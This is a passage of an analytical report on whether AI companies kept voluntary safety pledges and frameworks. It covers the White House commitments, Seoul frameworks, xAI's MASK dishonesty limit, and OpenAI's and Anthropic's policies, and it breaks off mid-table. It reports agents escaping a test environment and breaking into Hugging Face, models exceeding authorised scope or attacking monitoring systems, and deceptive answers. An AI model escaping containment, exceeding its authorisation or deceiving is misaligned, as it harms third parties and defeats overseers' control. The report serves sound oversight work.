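In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report publicly on the results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they set themselves. Neither pledge gave an agency the job of monitoring compliance, so outsiders have had to judge it mainly from what the companies publish. By contrast, the SEC assigned three monitors to each bank in its voluntary programme for investment banks.

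### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The companies promised to:

- test new models by red-teaming, in which insiders and outside experts try to make a model do harm
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model
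- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people understand the technology.

Some of these commitments are fairly easy to check, such as offering a reward for finding flaws. Others rule out very little. The seventh, for instance, commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The commitments about particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4. Read literally, they did not require a company whose model only matched GPT-4 to publish a report on it.

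The Seoul pledge was about safety frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the signatories, along with companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. A company that could not do so would not develop or deploy the model, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. The companies were also to release details of their thresholds before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025 and to be open about how they carried out the pledge, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

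The companies promised not to deploy a dangerous model, but each decided for itself how much danger was too much. A company could therefore keep the promise by setting its thresholds high.

### Scoring the White House pledge

Eight more companies signed a revised version of the White House pledge in September 2023. The revised text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's previous best. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the commitments.

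They collected documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to look for more. Two of the researchers then scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator independently. They agreed on 363 of them (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described:

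*Score = indicators with sufficient public evidence ÷ 30*

OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Apple came last with four, or 13%. The mean was 52.3% in the full version of the study, but 53.3% in the text and 54% in the abstract of the shorter version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings. Some companies' scores also differ between the versions. Microsoft, for example, scored 83.3% in the full version and 73.3% in the shorter one.

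The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The text of the conference version gives an average of 22.9%, but that must be a mistake. With three indicators, the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Both versions report that 11 companies earned no points and that no company earned all three, so the other five could have earned at most ten points, or 20.8%.

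### What a zero means

A company could score zero on an indicator because it had done nothing, or because it had kept its promise without telling the public. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it reasonable to judge disclosures because the companies had made their promises publicly and said they supported transparency. They also thought it fairer to ignore leaks and press reports, since each company could then control its score by deciding what to publish.

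The mean of 52% therefore shows that the companies had published convincing evidence for about half of the indicators, not that they broke about half their promises. A zero is weaker evidence of a broken promise if a company that had kept the promise would have had a reason to stay quiet about it.

A company had some reason to stay silent about how it protects model weights, because a detailed account of the security might help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so companies did not have to stay completely silent to be safe. The average score of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse. Such a reward works only if researchers know about it, so a company that offers one will normally advertise it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment too, and in most of those cases the most likely explanation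 is that they had no suitable scheme.

The scoring could also make companies look better than they were. They scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. All 16 earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium organised by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues were not sure that members shared information about risks there. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because the evidence came from the companies, a company could earn a point by describing a practice that its staff ignored.

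The scores also do not show that the pledge changed what companies did. In the full version, the July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the commitments better, the same self-selection problem that complicated the studies of Responsible Care. Some companies also made promises that fitted them poorly, such as promising to protect model weights when they mostly did not develop models.

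A weak effort can also count as a kept promise under yes-or-no scoring. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, said the promise was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably kept it.

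Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, which he considered a breach. Wang and colleagues, who used evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full marks for rewards. Either OpenAI had changed the scheme by then, or Wang and colleagues applied a more generous standard than Stein-Perlman.

The pledge was more specific about testing whether models could copy themselves. According to Transformer, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it had no specific test for self-replication but assessed whether its models could carry out cyber operations autonomously, an ability that might come before self-replication. That may have been a sensible substitute, but the White House text listed self-replication separately.

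### Scoring the promises themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies promised in the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, not whether they kept those promises. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

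A company could score well on this measure by publishing a strict framework and ignoring it, while a careful company with a short, vague framework would score badly. Anthropic's 34% here therefore doesn't contradict its score of 80% or more from Wang and colleagues, and neither figure measures how safe the company's models are.

The low scores help explain why it is hard to tell whether companies have kept the Seoul pledge. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. An observer cannot show that a company broke a rule that only lists what it may consider. None of the companies scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. xAI did write a rule with a number in it, which is easier to check.

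### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework on 10 February 2025. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not restrict any model that xAI had already built or was building. xAI planned to release an updated version within three months but missed that date, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reported. The draft had also failed to explain how the company would choose and apply its safeguards. xAI issued a fuller framework on 20 August, about six months after the Seoul deadline.

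The August framework said that xAI would deploy a system only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", meaning that it lied in fewer than half of the test cases. MASK is a set of questions used to compare what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a lie as a statement that the model knows to be false and intends others to believe.

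About a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Gallagher put its dishonesty rate at 71.9% in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The Information, citing company documents, also reported that the release had broken the policy. Stein-Perlman had pointed out the violation and accused xAI of trying to keep it quiet.

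xAI's defence, as Gallagher reports it, was that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. There is something to this, since MASK tests how a model answers questions, and someone who wants a program repaired may never ask it anything similar. But the rule made no exception for coding models, as AI Lab Watch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI had also presented the limit as a protection against losing control of its models. Gallagher argues that this danger is greater with a model that can carry out tasks on a computer than with one that only talks.

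If xAI had written the exception into the framework in August, outsiders could have debated whether it was wise. Because the exception appeared only when a model was over the limit, it looks more like xAI changed the rule's meaning to allow a release. Complying would have required xAI to delay or retrain the model. The departure is therefore fairly strong evidence that the limit did not govern the company's decisions, at least for this kind of product.

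xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but must mean a dishonesty rate, since she describes it as just below the threshold. The model complied with the rule, but the score alone does not show whether xAI had trained it further to meet the limit or had changed the test. The company uses a modified version of MASK, and says that it penalises undesirable behaviour during training.

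xAI later dropped the limit without publishing an account of the change, as Zhu found. It still used the test in April 2026, when it included deception among the evaluations in the Grok 4.20 model card. A company can go on measuring something after it has stopped promising to act on the result.

Meeting the limit would not have shown that a model was safe. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The limit was also lenient, since a model could lie in 49 of 100 test cases and pass. The 71.9% score is therefore better evidence of how xAI treats its rules than of how dangerous the coding model was.

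### Google's Deep Think update

The complaint against Google is that it relied on safety tests of an older model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for a new evaluation whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

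The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety tests, and that these had confirmed it could safely release the model.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model since the update. If so, people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. The scores are not conclusive either, because they compare the new Deep Think with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro and not with the previous Deep Think, so some of the gain may have come from the mode itself.

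Google's framework, however, required an evaluation after any material increase in performance, regardless of the cause or the underlying model. Unless the old Deep Think had already scored close to 84.6%, it would be hard to deny that the new score was such an increase. If Google ran its additional tests before the launch, it probably followed this rule. According to Gallagher, Google's reply gave neither dates nor results, so outsiders could not tell whether the tests came before the launch or whether they covered the dangers in the framework. On Google's account, then, it fell short only on openness, which the Seoul pledge had also promised.

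Google had already been late with safety information in spring 2025, when it published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after releasing the model, which it had described as experimental. The White House pledge required a report on every significant new model but set no deadline. The delay therefore did not clearly violate the pledge's wording, although the first users had no model card to consult.

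Outsiders found the problem at both companies by comparing a written rule with a published score. They could not compel the companies to answer, and neither pledge named anyone who could settle the disagreement.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a new pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond the environments meant to contain them during tests.

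The accord asks for four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

- The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keeps them from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
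- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

The 2023 pledge mostly covered what companies should do, such as test their models and protect the weights. The accord says more about who should check that they have done it, but it has no penalties. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

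Each company finds its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single testing method. The industrial plants in Gujarat also found their own auditors, and this arrangement produced many false reports. An AI company's auditor might be more honest, especially if its other clients value its reputation, but the accord does not remove the conflict of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter requirements for auditors.

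The auditor's findings go to the board committee. That could help if executives have been playing down a problem, as they did at Peach Bottom, but outsiders will see the findings only if the company publishes them. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. Antitrust law also limited the penalties that the chemical companies could agree to impose on one another.

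On 3 December, officials met representatives of the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports, citing a White House statement, that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies would also announce by then how they would introduce internal controls. They committed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

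Outsiders can check whether a company meets these dates, whereas the 2023 pledge mostly gave them nothing definite to check. Under the same dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply.

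## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI signed both joint pledges and the September accord. It published its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, before companies were asked for such rules at the Seoul summit. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, was still current in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had for the first time reached the framework's highest level of danger.

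### What the High and Critical levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

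| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Gives a novice real help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work of making a biological one without human help |
| **Cybersecurity** | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
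| **AI self-improvement** | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by making several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

A High rating in any category requires security controls that protect the model from theft and tampering. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment".

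For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not define that standard. An appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users do, but states that the list is not definitive. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

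### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI staff run automated tests on each new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. It also reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

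One clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI mentioned this clause in its summary of the new version, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had acknowledged an adjustment, but they would depend largely on OpenAI to know whether it had met the other conditions.

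### Whether the text guarantees any safeguard

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined the document with a method from the study of designed objects. The method, called affordance analysis, asks how strongly an object pushes people towards an action or away from it. A sign on a door requests that people stay out, and they can ignore it, while a locked door refuses them. Coggins and colleagues looked for the equivalent of locks in the framework and drew three conclusions:

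- The framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands none. It gives priority to three of the 24 categories in a widely used catalogue of risks.
- It encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities.
- It allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if competitors do so.

The framework's language is firmer than the word "requests" suggests. It says that High models "must have safeguards" before release and that every covered model undergoes the automated tests. Coggins and colleagues discount this language partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". But by that standard, no written rule, including NASA's launch rules, demands anything. Their objection is to how OpenAI enforces the framework, and rewording the framework would not address it.

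Their second conclusion overstates what the framework says. OpenAI said it removed the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its decisions. The framework therefore permits OpenAI to release a model below High without special safeguards, but does not urge it to do so.

The third conclusion is better supported. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no figure for what is sufficient, and the chief executive can accept whatever risk remains. Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board would restrain him, partly because, they say, he co-leads its safety committee. Their source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, but that does not show who was on it in September 2025. The board's power to reverse a decision is a check on paper, but the framework does not specify when the board must use it.

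The study's title is therefore right in the sense that the chief executive can legitimately decide that almost any set of safeguards is enough. But OpenAI might still follow a loosely worded rule faithfully, and the events of 2026 are better evidence of whether it does than the wording is.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But the model passed all of OpenAI's three warning tests, including one in which it completed 80% of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High, so it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

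OpenAI then had to judge whether those safeguards were good enough. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on many requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over these findings, because jailbreaks were hard to find and it could still detect and ban the people who used them. Those arguments are reasonable, but the framework has no standard that an outsider could use to judge whether six jailbreaks were too many.

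The public dispute was about the safeguards against misalignment. Four passages in the framework bear on it:

- The safeguards column of the cybersecurity row requires protection "against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment of a High model. It does not mention autonomy.
- The column beside it describes the risk. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get past OpenAI's monitoring or containment could undermine its control of every other risk.
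- A separate table covers abilities that OpenAI is still researching. It defines long-range autonomy as carrying out a long series of actions, enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's possible response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category.
- An appendix lists ways to show that a model's misalignment safeguards are adequate. One is to show through tests of long-range autonomy that the model cannot act autonomously in the way OpenAI fears.

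In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. The text could suggest that every internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had also questioned Google about Deep Think, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment, could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the rule's wording did not look ambiguous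 to him. The accusation had legal weight because a California statute had just begun to require large developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure related skills, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

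OpenAI's reading has some support. A safeguard in one column is presumably meant to address the risk in the next column, and the only risk in that row that comes from the model's own behaviour involves autonomy. A reader could also read the entry in the research table as applying only to models that have the ability it describes.

But the sentence that imposes the requirement does not include the condition, and the appendix is stronger evidence against OpenAI. It treats a lack of autonomy as one way to meet the requirement, which implies that the requirement already applies, and it calls for tests to establish that lack. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It also said that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, because the monitoring reviewed the model's activity only afterwards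 and could not prevent harm.

The evidence about the model itself was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the attack simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. It may well have lacked the level of autonomy the framework describes.

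OpenAI nevertheless used opposite standards of proof in the same document. It assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule this out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen evidence of it. NASA's managers used the second standard before the Challenger launch, when they accepted that a seal was safe because nobody could prove that it would fail.

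To comply with the requirement as written, OpenAI would have had to build stronger internal monitoring or limit its staff's use of its best coding model while it was trying to regain the lead in AI coding. It chose the reading that required neither. It published that reading on the day of the launch, before anyone had accused it, so critics could contest it. But OpenAI had also had time to amend the text, since Coulton (2025) had reported in December, in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, that the company was already planning for High models. The episode suggests that in early 2026 the framework did more to govern OpenAI's protections against misuse by customers than its protections against its own models.

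### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that would help them with the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model that OpenAI rated High, and on a more capable unreleased model.

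Several outside experts told Nolan that the models appeared to be Critical, which would require OpenAI to halt their development under the framework. Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but said the models might not qualify. A model that qualifies by finding unknown flaws must find them at "all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the agents had used the most severe kind.

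The break-in was strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but because of other gaps in the wording, it did not clearly settle the model's rating. The same test requires a model to defeat "many" well-defended systems, and the agents had broken into one other company. The alternative test requires a model to carry out a new strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The agents came closer to meeting this test, but people could disagree about how new their strategy was.

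OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of the board's committee. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it called a different model the first it had designated Critical. It therefore never gave that designation to the unreleased model in the break-in, and it did not explain why in its announcements in August or on 1 September.

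The agents had worked for days without human direction, which also weakened OpenAI's argument from February. Even if only models with long-range autonomy needed misalignment safeguards, these models seemed to have that autonomy, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every test or training run in which models used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

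OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, with a system expanded after the incident, so the result may overstate how well the monitoring works. It still suggests that better monitoring would have given staff time to intervene.

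The agents in this incident did the kind of damage that misalignment safeguards exist to prevent. OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, so its customers were working under stronger controls than its own researchers. The incident does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, since it involved later models. The framework also does not define "large-scale internal deployment", so whether a test run counts is debatable.

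### Astra and the order to halt development

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

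The framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development", but OpenAI halted only some of it. This can be defended on two grounds. First, OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, not that it was. Second, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework does not require anyone outside the company to see or approve them. OpenAI could therefore write a list of controls and resume any work that met them. This is a fair reading of the text, but it makes the halt much weaker than it sounds.

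By 18 August, the slowdown had included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a significant number of other projects were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the amount needed to run the monitored models.

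These cases were burdensome for OpenAI, but some of them may have had reasons other than the framework. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and critics and reporters were watching closely. A company that ignored its framework might still have paused training to protect its computers and reputation. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the break-in. The measures it adopted for Astra on 7 August are better evidence that the threshold mattered, because Astra had not taken part in the attack and OpenAI introduced the measures as soon as it thought the model might be Critical.

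On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and had turned them into working attacks. The company could have disputed the rating, since the phrase "all severity levels" left room for argument, as Johnston had noticed in July. In February it had settled a doubt about the text in its own favour, but this time it accepted the stricter label, which brought more scrutiny and more restrictions on a product it wanted to sell. That is evidence that the threshold influenced its conduct, although few people would have believed a denial after the break-in.

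OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, 25 days after it had first said that the model might be Critical. It gave some test results:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards. Astra never did.

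OpenAI also planned to monitor the released model for unauthorised actions and stop them automatically. At first, only a group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned ordinary users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Such interruptions are a commercial cost.

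Astra behaved better than its predecessor in these tests, but the results do not show that it met a Critical standard, because OpenAI had not published one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but its announcement of the rating still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI broke no commitment, because it had not promised the update. But outsiders had no rule written in advance that they could use to check OpenAI's most consequential decision yet under the framework.

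OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. It said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place. This sequence is consistent with the framework if those requirements met the Critical standard, which the framework left unspecified.

### Practice changes before the text

In February, OpenAI promised to clarify the framework's sentence on misalignment safeguards. In a separate document about its legal duties in May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it managed the most serious risks. On 18 August, the company announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. It said recent progress called for an approach that went beyond the current text.

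OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early November. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October OpenAI revised a different document, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The Model Spec does not set capability thresholds or conditions under which OpenAI must halt development.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's practice had become stricter than its framework. Business Today reported that by late October the company was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its staff's use of its coding agent. When a model in training reached the internet without permission in September, the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. In the July incident, the agents had been free for more than a day before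 they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had described the new monitoring publicly, so it could not drop the practice as quietly as an unwritten custom. But a practice described in a blog post is easier to abandon than one required by the framework. If OpenAI later decided that monitoring used too much computing power, it could reduce the monitoring without revising the framework or explaining the change.

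Responsibility for the framework's tests may also have changed that summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement research all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the two accounts partly agree, since the newspaper had also said that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate risks. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

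Even if the report is accurate, the change would not have violated the framework, which assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board but does not require a preparedness team. The change could still affect how well the framework works, because the advisory group depends on the reports it receives, and specialists in separate teams may each miss a danger that involves several of their fields. The break-in involved both cyber ability and autonomy, and OpenAI had good tests for only one.

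In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had held back another model, shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI sacrificed a planned product launch, but it was still under close scrutiny, so it had reasons besides the framework to be careful.

The framework might have allowed the release. Its appendix on misalignment, written for High models, accepts several kinds of evidence that a model is safe enough, including good behaviour and effective oversight that detects and stops harmful actions. OpenAI could have argued that its new monitoring would contain a model that sometimes exceeded its instructions. If the report is right, OpenAI did not rely on that argument, and its practice was stricter than the framework's text.

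## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic promised to pause development whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, though it still paused some of its work that summer.

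### The pause in the 2023 text

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level set the safeguards required for a given degree of danger. Anthropic put its own models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to add much risk of a catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

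A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. One task was to break into a mock-up of Anthropic's service and use it for free. Anthropic had to make the weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal before training an ASL-3 model, and it could release the model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

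Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better techniques. It aimed to design the tests with a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the tests would give a warning at 10. If a test at just under 10 units found nothing, the next one would take place at just under 40, so training could pass the warning level but would stop before 60.

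What happened after an alarm depended on how well Anthropic had prepared and how dangerous the model was:

- If the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training.
- If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a better test and update the policy before it resumed.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place.
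- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out using another company's dangerous model as an excuse for a dangerous model of its own. It allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

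Anthropic ran and interpreted the tests itself. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

### Four missed requirements

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and identified four ways it had fallen short. It listed them on the web page with the policy's version history, alongside a new version, 2.0.

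| What the 2023 policy required | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
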